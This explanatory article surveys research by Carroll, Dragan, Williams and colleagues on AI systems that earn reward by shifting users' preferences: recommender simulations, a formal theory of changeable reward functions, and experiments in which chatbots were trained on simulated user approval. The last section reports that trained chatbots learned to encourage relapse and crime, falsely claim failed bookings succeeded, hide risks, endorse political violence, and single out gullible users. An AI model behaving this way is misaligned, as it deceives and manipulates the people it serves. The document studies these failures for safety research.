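# Marcus Williams's work in Micah Carroll and Anca Dragan's research on AI and preference manipulation

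## Background: recommender systems that gain by changing what users want

Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and Anca Dragan are AI safety researchers who have studied how an AI system rewarded for pleasing people can sometimes earn more by changing those people than by serving them. Williams works at OpenAI on monitoring for deception and scheming, the hidden pursuit of aims an AI system's developers did not intend. He did independent research on preference modelling before joining Carroll's stream of fellows at MATS, an AI safety fellowship programme, in summer 2024, according to the MATS profile page *Marcus Williams*. Carroll is now also at OpenAI, in safety oversight research, and on leave from a doctorate at UC Berkeley, according to MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team*. Dragan, who advised that doctorate with Stuart Russell, directs AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind and is an associate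 professor at Berkeley, according to FAR.AI's *Anca Dragan*. In *What to optimize for*, a July 2025 conference talk, Dragan described moving from robot arms to self-driving cars to Google's Gemini models, and a lasting interest in what a system should maximise more than in how to maximise it.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues simulated feeds that gain by changing their users' tastes in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). In 2024, Carroll, Dragan and others published a theory of alignment for people whose preferences an AI system can change. Carroll lists both papers at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Williams joined the research with a third paper, in November 2024, which showed language models learning to manipulate simulated users whose approval served as the reward.

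### A feed that earns by the click

A recommender system chooses what a person sees next on a video site, in a shop or on a social network. One example is a video feed rewarded for clicks. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose the next videos, based on what the viewer has seen and clicked so far. Its *reward* is the number it is trained to maximize, here the count of clicks. The *horizon* is how many future steps count toward the reward, and a *myopic* system counts only the next one. A *preference shift* is a change in what the viewer wants, whatever its cause.

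Suppose a viewer clicks on 30% of cooking videos and 20% of true-crime videos, but would click on 60% of true-crime videos after being shown twenty in a row. A myopic policy, which maximizes only the chance of an immediate click, shows her cooking and gets about 30 clicks over 100 videos. A policy that maximizes total clicks over all 100 videos shows her only true crime and gets about 52, with 4 from the first twenty videos and 48 from the remaining eighty. Each click earns the same reward whether the policy served her existing taste or changed it.

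Systems that optimise over long horizons are usually trained with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and repeats more often those that bring more reward. Recommender companies' interest in this method had grown quickly by 2022. One of the original motives was benign, since a feed optimised only for the next click tends to favour clickbait, and optimising over a longer period was supposed to fix that.

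### Influence and manipulation

Every feed influences its viewers to some degree, so an objection to one must rest on more than influence. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) draws four criteria from earlier writing on manipulation: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Existing definitions combine these criteria in different ways.

A system has an incentive for a behaviour when that behaviour raises its reward in training. The true-crime feed has an incentive to shift its viewer's taste. Researchers can look for such incentives by diagramming causes and effects. If a path leads from the system's actions through the viewer's preferences to the reward, the system has an incentive to control those preferences. It may still not act on that incentive, because it has too little data or training stops at a mediocre policy.

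Carroll, Chan and colleagues attribute intent to a system when its behaviour can be understood as part of reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. They make no claim about machine minds, and they do not excuse designers from responsibility. In a formal version by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, an agent intends an action if it performed the action, had alternatives, and, according to its own model of the world, stood to gain at least as much from the action as from any alternative. This is hard to apply to a recommender because nobody can directly inspect its model of the world, if it has one.

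Covertness is the degree to which a person does not know how the system is trying to change her. If she knows and agrees, she is open to persuasion, but if she knows and does not agree, she is being coerced. Harm is the most contested of the four because it requires judging which changes are bad. For example, switching organ donation from opt-in to opt-out greatly raises registrations through inertia, and many people would call the result good.

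The distinction matters for a system such as a mathematics tutor that orders exercises to improve learning. The tutor has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless if it did not act on that incentive. Some researchers have proposed treating all intentional influence as manipulative, whether or not it causes harm. That rule is easier to apply, but under it the tutor would count as manipulative along with the true-crime feed. Carroll, Chan and colleagues did not settle on a definition, but they thought precaution was warranted without one.

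The 2022 study came before these four criteria and uses the word "manipulate" more loosely. It focuses on incentive and uses a numerical proxy for harm. Its scores don't measure intent or covertness.

### Predicting a shift before deployment

A company can deploy a new policy and watch how it changes users, but by then the change has happened. To avoid this, Carroll and colleagues proposed learning from old interaction data how preferences change, then using the result to simulate the new policy before deploying it.

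Their user model represents a person's preferences at step t as a vector uₜ, a list of numbers, and the item she chooses as a vector xₜ of the same length. Engagement is the product of the two:

engagement at step t = uₜ · xₜ

In the experiments, both vectors have two entries and length one, so preferences and items are directions on a circle and engagement is the cosine of the angle between them. A user whose preferences point to 130 degrees has an engagement of 1 with an item at 130 degrees, 0.64 with an item at 80 degrees, and −0.77 with an item at 270 degrees.

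The company observes only slates (the lists of items on offer) and what users chose from them, never the users' preferences, uₜ. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to predict preferences indirectly. The network takes the history of slates and choices and produces a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. A choice model, which is a formula for how likely someone with given preferences is to pick each item, then converts that distribution into a prediction of the next choice. Training corrects the network by comparing this prediction with the actual choice. Because each predicted choice is calculated from predicted preferences, the network must learn how preferences change, even though its training data don't include them.

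To forecast preferences under a new policy, the method uses that policy to pick a slate, draws a simulated choice from the network's prediction, adds both to the history and repeats. Averaging many such runs gives the expected path of preferences. A second network estimates a user's initial preferences from later behaviour, so the method can also estimate how her preferences would have developed under a different policy from the start.

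The method's main weakness is that the researchers assume they know the choice model, which describes how wants turn into clicks. They argue that the problem is too hard without some such assumption, because one would have to infer both people's wants and the choice model from the same clicks. When they tried a somewhat wrong choice model, the method's estimates stayed close to the best attainable. Larger errors in the choice model made the estimates worse, but they also made predictions of people's choices worse, which a real company could observe.

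### Safe shifts and the penalty

A forecast of preference shifts does not show which ones are bad. Carroll and colleagues named a few "safe" shifts instead of defining bad ones, and treated large departures from the safe shifts as a reason for suspicion. This approach is deliberately conservative and will flag some harmless changes.

The researchers used two baselines. The first is the user's initial preferences, u₀, so that any change counts as a departure. They call this baseline "very crude", since people change their minds for good reasons and don't want a feed that keeps their preferences fixed. The second is the *natural preference shift*, which is how preferences would develop without the system. Ideally, it would be based on a user who could survey all content and choose freely among it. No data on such a user exist, so the researchers used a user who receives random recommendations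 as an approximation, a choice that the 2024 theory paper later criticised.

To compare a policy with a baseline, write vₜ for the preferences the user would have had under the safe shift. The distance is

D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · vₜ]

where Σₜ adds over all steps and E takes the average over the user's possible choices. The first product is the engagement that the chosen items produced. The second is what the same items would have been worth to the person she would otherwise have become. Take a single step in which a policy has moved a user from 130 to 270 degrees and she picks an item at 270. Her engagement is 1, her initial self would have got −0.77 from that item, and the step adds 1.77 to D. Had her preferences stayed put, it would have added nothing.

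The penalised objective subtracts D from engagement once for each baseline, with weights p and q. Writing nₜ for natural preferences and collecting terms, each step contributes

(1 − p − q)(xₜ · uₜ) + p(xₜ · u₀) + q(xₜ · nₜ)

The penalty thus effectively scores recommendations by the preferences of three versions of the same user: the one the policy produced, the one who first opened the app, and the one who would have developed on random recommendations. Carroll and colleagues weighted the three equally (p = q = 1/3), which they describe as hedging. No one knows what value to put on a preference shift, but ordinary engagement training in effect sets it to zero.

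### The simulation

Testing any of this requires knowing what users want, so the researchers built artificial users. The dataset held 10,000 trajectories of 10 steps each, with 7,500 used to train the network and the rest to check it. Half the trajectories came from a policy that picked at random among slates dominated by one type of content, and half from a policy that showed an even mix of content types 80 per cent of the time. The natural-shift baseline is therefore close to the training data, which may not be the case on a real platform.

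The artificial users' preferences start near 130 degrees, with a standard deviation of 20. They drift towards the preferences that users expect the next feed to satisfy, a rule adapted from an economic theory by Douglas Bernheim and colleagues. Users also overestimate how much the next feed will resemble the current one, so a lopsided feed shifts their preferences further than it would if they predicted accurately.

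The users tend to drift towards two points on the circle, at 80 and 270 degrees. Near these points they choose less randomly and stick more closely to their preferences, so they engage more. The effect is much stronger at 270. With an even mix of content on offer, the choice formula gives an average engagement of about 0.45 per step for a user at 80 degrees and about 0.86 for a user at 270. Under random recommendations, most of these users drift towards 80, the nearer point. A policy with a long enough horizon could increase engagement by moving them to 270.

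Carroll and colleagues trained four policies, myopic and long-horizon, each with and without the penalty. The table gives each policy's total engagement per trajectory, averaged over 1,000 trajectories. Engagement is measured first by the preferences users ended up having, then by each of the two baselines. Both training and scoring here used the artificial users' true rules instead of the learned network.

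| Policy | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the longer horizon raises engagement from 5.71 to 7.49, which makes the product better on the company's usual measure, but the other measures get worse. The items that users chose under the long-horizon policy would have been worth −0.08 to their initial selves, so D against initial preferences is 7.49 − (−0.08) = 7.57, about twice the myopic policy's 3.72. The summed score falls from 9.69 to 6.33. The myopic policy also pushes users in the same direction, but less far.

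With the penalty, the long-horizon policy reaches a sum of 16.05 and an engagement of 5.28. The policy was trained to increase the sum, so a high sum shows that the training worked, but is little evidence that the sum is a good measure of what users value. The drop in engagement is more informative. Engagement is about 8 per cent lower than under the unpenalised myopic policy, which fits Carroll and colleagues' description of the drop as slight. But it is 30 per cent lower than under the unpenalised long-horizon policy, and a company that already uses long horizons would lose that much.

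Unlike a true distance, D can be negative. For the penalised long-horizon policy, D against initial preferences is 5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93. D would be zero if preferences had not moved, so the users did change, but the feed kept offering items that better suited their earlier preferences. D therefore measures whether a policy gains from a shift in preferences, not how large the shift is.

A real company would have to use the learned network instead of the true rules, and the results with the network are more mixed. Policies trained entirely on users simulated by the network came out in the right order when scored by the true rules, at 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without. The network's own estimates were less reliable. For the unpenalised long-horizon policy from the table, it estimated engagement under natural preferences at 2.05, when the true figure was −1.09. Its estimate of D against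 natural shifts was 3.53, less than half the true 8.58. It still ranked the penalised policy above the unpenalised one, so it could help a company choose between two candidates. It would be a poor basis for enforcing a fixed limit on shift, because it underestimated shift most for the unpenalised policy, which such a limit would most need to catch.

### What a built environment can show

Carroll and colleagues found manipulation in an environment they had built to reward it. They placed the higher-reward attractor on the far side of the circle from where users would drift, and made users pliable enough to reach it. They acknowledge choosing this setup so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and that "not all real settings will necessarily have that property". They also expect real people to change in more complicated ways, through beliefs about the world as well as about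 what is in the feed, and they concede that their "preferences" describe what someone picks in the moment, not what she wants over the long run.

Other simplifications also matter. The recommender chose among only six kinds of slate, and users had to pick something from every slate they saw. To speed up training, the researchers gave the policy running estimates of each user's preferences, computed from the true rules. They note that this makes the best policy easier to find without changing which policy is best.

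The simulation cannot show how often real feeds shift preferences for gain, or by how much. It does support the claim that if some preferences bring in more engagement than others, and a feed can move people towards them, ordinary training over a long horizon can produce a feed that does so without anyone having asked for it. The first condition is not unusual, since a platform may simply have more content for some tastes than for others. Training over a short horizon gives only partial protection. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that a company that keeps retraining and adjusting a myopic system, and keeps whichever version earns most, may still select for long-term influence.

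In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues studied the tweets shown to 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they compared the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement-based ranking with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They asked users about each tweet's tone, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The ranking favoured angry and partisan tweets, and users wanted the political tweets it chose less than those in the chronological feed. However, the audit covered a single point in time and did not measure whether the ranking had changed anyone's preferences.

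## The 2024 theory: what to optimise when people's preferences can be changed

The 2022 study could not establish which version of a user should judge a feed, so it gave three versions equal weight. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) asked whether any choice of version would work for AI systems in general. Their opening example is Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant refuses, it overrides what Alice wants now. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction may do best by soothing her worries about her health until she eats badly and feels content.

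Most methods for making AI systems act as people want avoid this problem by assuming that a person has one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues built a model without that assumption.

### A model in which the judge can change

Researchers usually describe sequential decisions with a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function. A *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process* (DR-MDP) adds the person's own changing state:

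M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R⟩

- S is the set of states the outside world can be in.
- Θ (theta) is the set of *cognitive states* the person can be in.
- A is the set of actions open to the AI.
- T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) is the probability of the next world state and the next cognitive state, given the current ones and the AI's action.
- R(s, a, s′ | θ) is the reward that a person in cognitive state θ assigns when the AI takes action a in state s and the world moves to s′.

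A cognitive state includes everything inside a person that affects her evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Carroll and colleagues chose this broad definition because existing methods for learning what people want can't separate them, and may treat hunger or a false belief as a preference.

A person in one cognitive state can also rate what happens while she is in another. For example, she can object today to a future in which an AI has manipulated her and she is happy about it. A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy earns the highest expected total reward under every cognitive state the person could reach.

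Carroll and colleagues assume an *inaction policy*, under which the AI always does nothing, and define influence by comparison with it. They call the course of the person's cognitive states under this policy the *natural reward evolution*. A policy influences the person if it changes the probabilities of that course. An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that is best for the objective influences the person. This definition is broader than the cause-and-effect test for incentives described earlier, because it also counts side effects. For example, an objective that rewarded only random behaviour would create an influence incentive if random behaviour happened to change people.

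### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Natural Bob rates each act of influence −100 and each step of inaction 10, while converted Bob rates them 100 and −100. The best policy is never to influence him by natural Bob's ratings but always to influence him by converted Bob's, which makes the case normatively ambiguous.

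Suppose the AI starts with natural Bob, and his current self scores each step. The first act of influence costs 100 and each later one earns 100, so over H steps constant influence earns

−100 + 100(H − 1)

Inaction earns 10H over H steps. Influence earns 0 over two steps, compared with 20 for inaction, and 100 over three steps, compared with 30, so influence earns more from the third step on. Which choice is better depends on which version of Bob does the scoring, as these totals for ten steps show.

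| Whose evaluation counts | Always influence | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Initial Bob | −1,000 | 100 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 800 | 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 1,000 | 100 |

If final Bob's preferences are used to evaluate the AI, it has an incentive to influence him even when it acts only once, because he judges the change after he has been converted. Using initial Bob's preferences protects him here, but only because he starts in his natural state. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the same objective rewards the AI for keeping him one, and for converting him back if he ever changes his mind by chance. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking Bob again later and retraining the system may not help, since by then he would ask to stay as he is.

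Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning resemble the second row, because each click comes from the user as she is at that moment. Maximising the sum of such scores can even lead an AI to act against a preference that the person holds in every state. In another example, a person rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0 in her first state, and inaction at 25 and influence at 20 in her second. She prefers inaction in both states, but the AI gets a higher total by moving her to the second state and keeping her there, because she rates both actions higher in that state.

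### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that an AI system could maximise.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at each step | Often pays for changing her into someone easier to please |
| Final reward | The person as she is at the end | Ignores every earlier self, so it pays for any change she ends up rating highly |
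| Initial reward | The person as she is at the start | Can lock in her starting views, or leave her miserable in pursuit of them |
| Natural-shift reward | The person she would have become without the AI | Can't aim to improve on that course, and can still push her off it |
| Constrained real-time reward | Her current self, but only policies that leave her natural course unchanged are allowed | Often leaves only inaction |
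| Myopic reward | Her current self, for the next step only | Still allows quick forms of influence and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and the AI may still push her away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every version she could become, each comparing the policy with inaction | Often leaves only inaction |

The natural-shift row is the baseline from the 2022 study, and the example of Derek the poet shows how it fails. Derek's greatest ambition is to write poetry, even if it won't make him happy. Without the AI, he never starts writing and keeps his ambition. If an AI encouraged him, he would become a poet and hate it, at −10 per step. The natural-shift objective scores everything by the preferences Derek would have had without the AI. Those preferences still favour being a poet, so the best policy under this objective pushes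 him into poetry and keeps him there. The 2022 objective also counted initial preferences, but Derek's are the same as the ones he would have had without the AI.

Initial reward makes the same mistake with Derek, though it leaves natural Bob alone. Real-time reward leaves Derek alone and converts Bob.

### Two readings of RLHF

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paid annotators compare responses, a *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and training pushes the chatbot towards responses the reward model scores highly. Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF to two of the eight objectives, depending on what counts as a step.

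RLHF resembles final reward if each token (a word or part of a word) is a step, because annotators judge a response after they have read all of it. A chatbot can then gain reward by winning them over as they read, whether through flattery, an air of authority or leaving out information. This interpretation assumes that every token can change the annotator's mind and that annotators return to the same starting state before each response. Carroll and colleagues admit that it stretches the idea of preference change. If each turn of a conversation is a step instead, RLHF resembles the myopic objective, because training usually rewards only the next response.

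The likenesses also depend on three general simplifications:

- The information available to the system is enough to identify the cognitive state of the person giving feedback.
- People in the same cognitive state evaluate things alike and change in the same way.
- Training covers the range of situations and cognitive states that the system will meet in use.

Without them, the reward model learns an unplanned mixture of many people's evaluations. Carroll and colleagues treat such a mixture as a privileged reward, and expect it to also give the AI an incentive to influence people.

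Sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, fits both readings, so it is weak evidence for either. Moreover, in standard RLHF the direct incentive is to influence the annotator, who may never meet the user. The theory applies more directly when users rate the chatbot. A thumbs up or down after every response would resemble real-time reward, and a single rating at the end of the conversation would resemble final reward. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues described training on real-time user ratings as a possible variant not known to be common practice.

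### What the horizon changes

Some earlier researchers recommended myopic systems, which optimise only for immediate reward, as a safeguard against AI influence on people's preferences. Others gave examples in which such influence increases reward within a single step. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects of a longer optimisation horizon.

1. **It makes more kinds of influence possible.** A system trained over five steps can't learn a form of influence that takes ten.
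2. **It leaves more time to recover the cost.** The first act of influence on Bob earns 110 less than inaction, and each later one earns 90 more, so the AI needs two later steps to come out ahead.
3. **It can reveal harm that arrives late.** In the clickbait example, a feed can offer ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait earns more at once, but it disillusions the user, who then gives lower rewards. A system that counts only the next step chooses clickbait, and one that plans further ahead chooses news.

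The third effect was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a horizon long enough to remove clickbait may also be long enough to reward making users addicted, so no single horizon removes every influence incentive. The natural-shift baseline also fails here because it scores each step as if the user had never seen clickbait and still trusted the feed, which leaves out the loss of trust.

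The 2024 paper also gives a proof for the earlier warning about retraining myopic systems. If a feed always picks the video with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session, and the company keeps retraining the predictor on the results, the feed ends up with the same policy as long-horizon reinforcement learning, as long as the predictions are accurate enough.

Theorem 1 in the paper covers the second effect. It concerns simple cases in which nothing is random, the person has two possible cognitive states, and one act of influence moves her permanently from the first to the second. After changing her, the AI may be able to earn a higher average reward per step, as rated by her changed self, than the best it could earn without changing her, as rated by her original self. If so, then over a long enough horizon every policy that is best for real-time reward will change her, because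 the AI loses reward only once by influencing her, while the advantage grows with every step.

The theorem does not strictly cover Bob's case, because he reverts when the AI stops, but the same arithmetic applies. It also does not establish how long the horizon must be in practice or whether training would find the best policy.

### ParetoUD

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' attempt to permit good influence, such as that of a tutor or a therapy chatbot, without first defining it. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* (the UD in the name) if every version of the person that could come about rates it at least as highly as inaction:

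EU(π | θ) ≥ EU(π₀ | θ) for every θ in Θ

Here EU(π | θ) is the expected total reward of policy π as scored by a person in state θ, and π₀ is the inaction policy. ParetoUD picks a Pareto efficient policy from those that pass, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one version of the person and at least as good for all the rest.

Taylor, for example, is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Stuck Taylor, Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher disagree about which career is best, but all three think staying stuck is worst. ParetoUD therefore lets the AI encourage either career. It doesn't need to compare one version's scores with another's, which was the mistake in using real-time reward. Every other objective in the table can select a policy that some version of the person rates as worse than having no AI.

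The drawback is that any version of the person can veto a policy. A single act of influence in ten steps would cut natural Bob's total from 100 to −10, so he rejects it. In his example and in Derek's, doing nothing is the only policy that ParetoUD allows. Even versions of a person that only manipulation could produce get a veto, so converted Bob can block a policy even if the AI never converts him. The rule also favours the status quo. Converted Bob would score ten steps of inaction at −1,000, but he can't object to inaction because it is the standard of comparison.

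### Testing the premises

The theory assumes that an AI can change how people evaluate things. This is plausible for chatbots. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short discussions with a chatbot shifted people's moral judgements for at least two weeks.

The assumption that an inaction policy exists is harder to accept. A feed must show something, and researchers have compared feeds with posts in reverse chronological order, random recommendations and no platform at all. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as inaction, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. If they had picked clickbait, a feed that served news would have counted as influencing its users. They reply that the concept still helps in theory, and that developers have more reason to be cautious where inaction is hard to define. That advice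 is reasonable, but it does not solve the problem for ParetoUD, which only guarantees that a policy is no worse than whatever the designer has labelled inaction.

The examples are tiny, and Carroll and colleagues made up the numbers. They answer that each example only has to prove that an objective can fail. One counterexample shows that an objective is not safe everywhere, but not how often it would fail. The failure of eight objectives also doesn't rule out a ninth that works, and Carroll and colleagues claim only that a straightforward solution "may not exist". They also assume that designers know every reward function and how each one changes. They argue that this strengthens their case, because the problem remains even with full knowledge of what people say they want.

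A defender of real-time reward could accept Bob's ratings and conclude that the AI should convert him because that produces more total reward. Carroll and colleagues reply that this treats natural Bob's and converted Bob's ratings as being on one scale, which philosophers and economists dispute. The defender might then say that natural Bob should have stated a stronger objection if he really minded. But converted Bob could respond by raising his ratings, and each would keep strengthening his ratings to outweigh the other's.

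Carroll and colleagues use a variant of Bob's case to argue that choosing any objective involves a value judgement. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. Tired Diana dislikes nudges, while energised Diana wants them. The numbers are the same as in Bob's case, but many people who would leave Bob alone would nudge Diana. A formula based only on the numbers must treat both cases alike. One could object that the model leaves out whatever makes the cases different, and the researchers concede that their argument depends partly on this omission. But they doubt that designers could include everything relevant, especially for a system such as a social media feed, which influences people in many ways at once.

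Carroll and colleagues don't think a designer can avoid the choice by making the person's cognitive state part of the world's state and using one reward function for everything. The designer would still have to decide which self rates each step, and the most obvious way of doing so is equivalent to real-time reward. A person's "true" reward function would settle the matter, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could learn it from biased and inconsistent feedback, if it exists at all.

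Later work faces the same difficulty. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which Carroll co-wrote, concludes that avoiding manipulation requires distinguishing legitimate from illegitimate changes in values. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) finds that people's moral judgements shifted between sessions, which raises the question of which period's judgements an AI should follow. The rubric in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, has to distinguish "value distortion" from "legitimate value development", and does so partly by whether users later reject the change. That test would miss someone who, like Bob after his conversion, is content with the change.

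Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on DR-MDPs but criticise them for treating a person's values as a single layer. They distinguish immediate wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values, which can conflict at the same moment. Carroll and colleagues had acknowledged a related limitation, that their model cannot directly express a preference about how one's own preferences change. *Constructive Alignment* also objects that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice, as the 2024 paper had pointed out. Kanwal and Tran propose that a system should maximise its best estimate of a person's well-being within limits on how far it may shift her preferences and beliefs. This could permit more than ParetoUD does, but someone must still judge which changes are acceptable to set those limits. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem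 from one user to whole populations, where values also change through culture and from one generation to the next.

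## Williams's experiments: language models trained on users' approval

The 2024 theory describes which policies are best for a given reward, but a real training run may never find them. In *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training would lead a chatbot to manipulative policies. They rewarded language models for user feedback, such as a thumbs up, instead of annotator feedback. User feedback appeals to companies because it is free, tracks satisfaction and engagement, and lets them tailor a chatbot to each user. Williams and colleagues cite the makers of the chatbot apps Replika and Chai as already training on forms of it.

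### Who did what

Carroll proposed the project to Williams and another fellow, Constantin Weisser, at the start of his MATS stream. Williams and Carroll share first authorship. Williams was the main contributor to the code, led the design of the simulated environments and ran most of the experiments. The paper's statement of contributions also credits him with the ideas of switching to the training method KTO and starting with open-ended conversations instead of simpler test cases, both of which strengthened the results. Carroll wrote or reworked much of the code, reviewed almost all changes to it, coordinated the team and did most of the writing.

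Adhyyan Narang tested how harmful the trained models were, Weisser worked on the early versions and the pipeline for adding safety data, and Brendan Murphy sped up training. Dragan gave high-level advice, mainly on framing. The paper received an oral presentation and a spotlight at two NeurIPS workshops, according to MATS's *Constantin Weisser*. The team then published a revised version, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), at ICLR.

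### The training loop

Most experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta that already had safety training. Each round of training had four steps.

1. The chatbot talks to simulated users, starting each conversation from a prompt it has not seen before.
2. A second language model, told to take the user's point of view, rates each reply from 1 to 10. The reward is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability that the rating model gives to each.
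3. The researchers label the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs down. Out of 160 conversations, that makes ten of each, and they discard the other 140.
4. Training makes the chatbot more likely to give replies like those with a thumbs up, and less likely to give replies like those with a thumbs down.

The updated chatbot then starts the next round. Williams and colleagues repeated these rounds until the reward stopped rising. They studied the version with the highest reward because a company would probably choose that one.

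The fourth step uses KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization). Standard RLHF needs comparisons between two replies to the same prompt, which users rarely provide. KTO can learn from separate examples of good and bad replies, so it suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The team had begun with a variant of Expert Iteration, which trains only on the best conversations. That method led to similar behaviour, but more slowly and less reliably.

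Williams and colleagues blame the flawed feedback, not KTO, for what the chatbots learned, and they expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective. Expert Iteration produced similar results, but this supports their view only modestly, because the main difference between the two methods is that KTO also trains on bad examples.

### What the chatbots learned

Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 128,000 starting prompts for four environments, which cover 28 narrower topics such as gambling and flight booking.

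| Environment | Starting prompts | Chatbot replies per conversation | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 76,800 | 1 | Encourages harmful habits |
| Booking assistance | 12,800 | 2 | Hides failed bookings |
| Action advice | 25,600 | 2 | Nudges users towards risky acts |
| Political questions | 12,800 | 1 | Agrees with extreme views |

In the main runs, every user was *gameable*, meaning that harmful behaviour could win the user's positive feedback. The researchers call the resulting behaviour *feedback gaming*, in which a model wins good ratings by exploiting flaws in how people rate, without serving users well.

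**Therapy talk.** Users describe a problem such as drinking, theft or violence, and want the chatbot to approve of giving in to it. After training, the chatbot gave that approval. It encouraged a chef recovering from heroin addiction to relapse when he was nervous about a critic's visit, and it praised a pharmacist's plan to pay for her gambling by selling medicine taken from work.

In the booking assistance scenario, the chatbot tries to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, and the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. Users tend to give low ratings when they hear about errors. The trained chatbot sometimes claimed the booking had succeeded, sometimes questioned whether the user should go at all, and sometimes kept asking for details as though nothing had gone wrong.

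**Action advice.** Users are unsure whether to do something risky for the first time. After the chatbot replies, another model estimates how likely the user is to go ahead, and the simulation picks the outcome at random with that probability. Users who go ahead report a good experience, which tends to raise their later ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and users took the risk much more often. In one conversation, it encouraged a transplant patient to skip a dose of anti-rejection medicine.

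**Political questions.** Users ask for the chatbot's opinion in language that hints at their own views. The chatbot already tended to agree with them before training, and afterwards it endorsed even extreme positions. It told one user that political violence was necessary and cited Stalin as a success.

Before training, the chatbot behaved acceptably in almost all conversations, except for some of the action-advice ones. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. This surprised the researchers, because the method finds better-rated replies only through random variation, and safety training had often discouraged the best-rated replies. They found feedback gaming again when they repeated the training on Google's Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, so the result is not limited to Llama. All of these models are small compared with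 today's leading systems.

### Targeting 2% of users

Few real users would reward a therapy chatbot for approving of a relapse, and many would prefer a hard truth, so Williams and colleagues mixed gameable users with others in therapy talk. The chatbot sees notes on each user's history and character, similar to those from a commercial chatbot's memory feature. In these notes, gameable users seem gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the others seem independent. The two groups' simulated ratings also differ. In conversations about overspending, for example, gameable users want the chatbot to approve of it, while the others want to be told not to do it.

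When only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating the others properly. Carroll (2024) says in a conference talk, *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, that it acted with the other 98% much as it had before training. The gameable users fared about as badly as when they made up a larger share.

To illustrate this, the researchers wrote two records for Mateo, a restaurant owner who had shouted at his staff and snapped at his wife. The records differed only in his character traits. In one, he was open to feedback, and the chatbot offered to help him explore the causes of his anger. In the other, he considered the chatbot's advice infallible, and it blamed his staff and family and told him to shout more.

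Encouraging only the gameable 2% of users earns a chatbot the highest reward, because it would lose ratings from the other 98% if it encouraged everyone and from the 2% if it encouraged nobody. The team's blog post, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, argues that the number of gameable users matters more than their share, because training needs only enough examples to learn from. On a service with ten million users, 2% would be 200,000 people.

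#### Does the word "gullible" give the answer away?

The notes in the main experiment make it almost explicit which users the chatbot can exploit. At the suggestion of anonymous reviewers, Williams and colleagues tried four other cues in experiments where half of the users were gameable.

| What distinguishes gameable users | Result |
|---|---|
| Notes suggest they like red, while the others like blue | Learned faster than with the gullibility notes |
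| No notes, but a fairly clear difference in the first message | Learned faster than with the gullibility notes |
| No notes, and only a subtle difference in the first message | Struggles after one message, does better after two |
| No notes and identical first messages, so only later replies differ | Learned easily, but often misjudges users |

With identical first messages, 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, compared with 20% of those with other users. The conference version gives the same figures for subtle differences. The researchers estimate that the first figure could have reached only around 85% or 90%, because without the gullibility notes, the model that measured harm did not count some encouragement, such as encouragement to overeat, as harmful.

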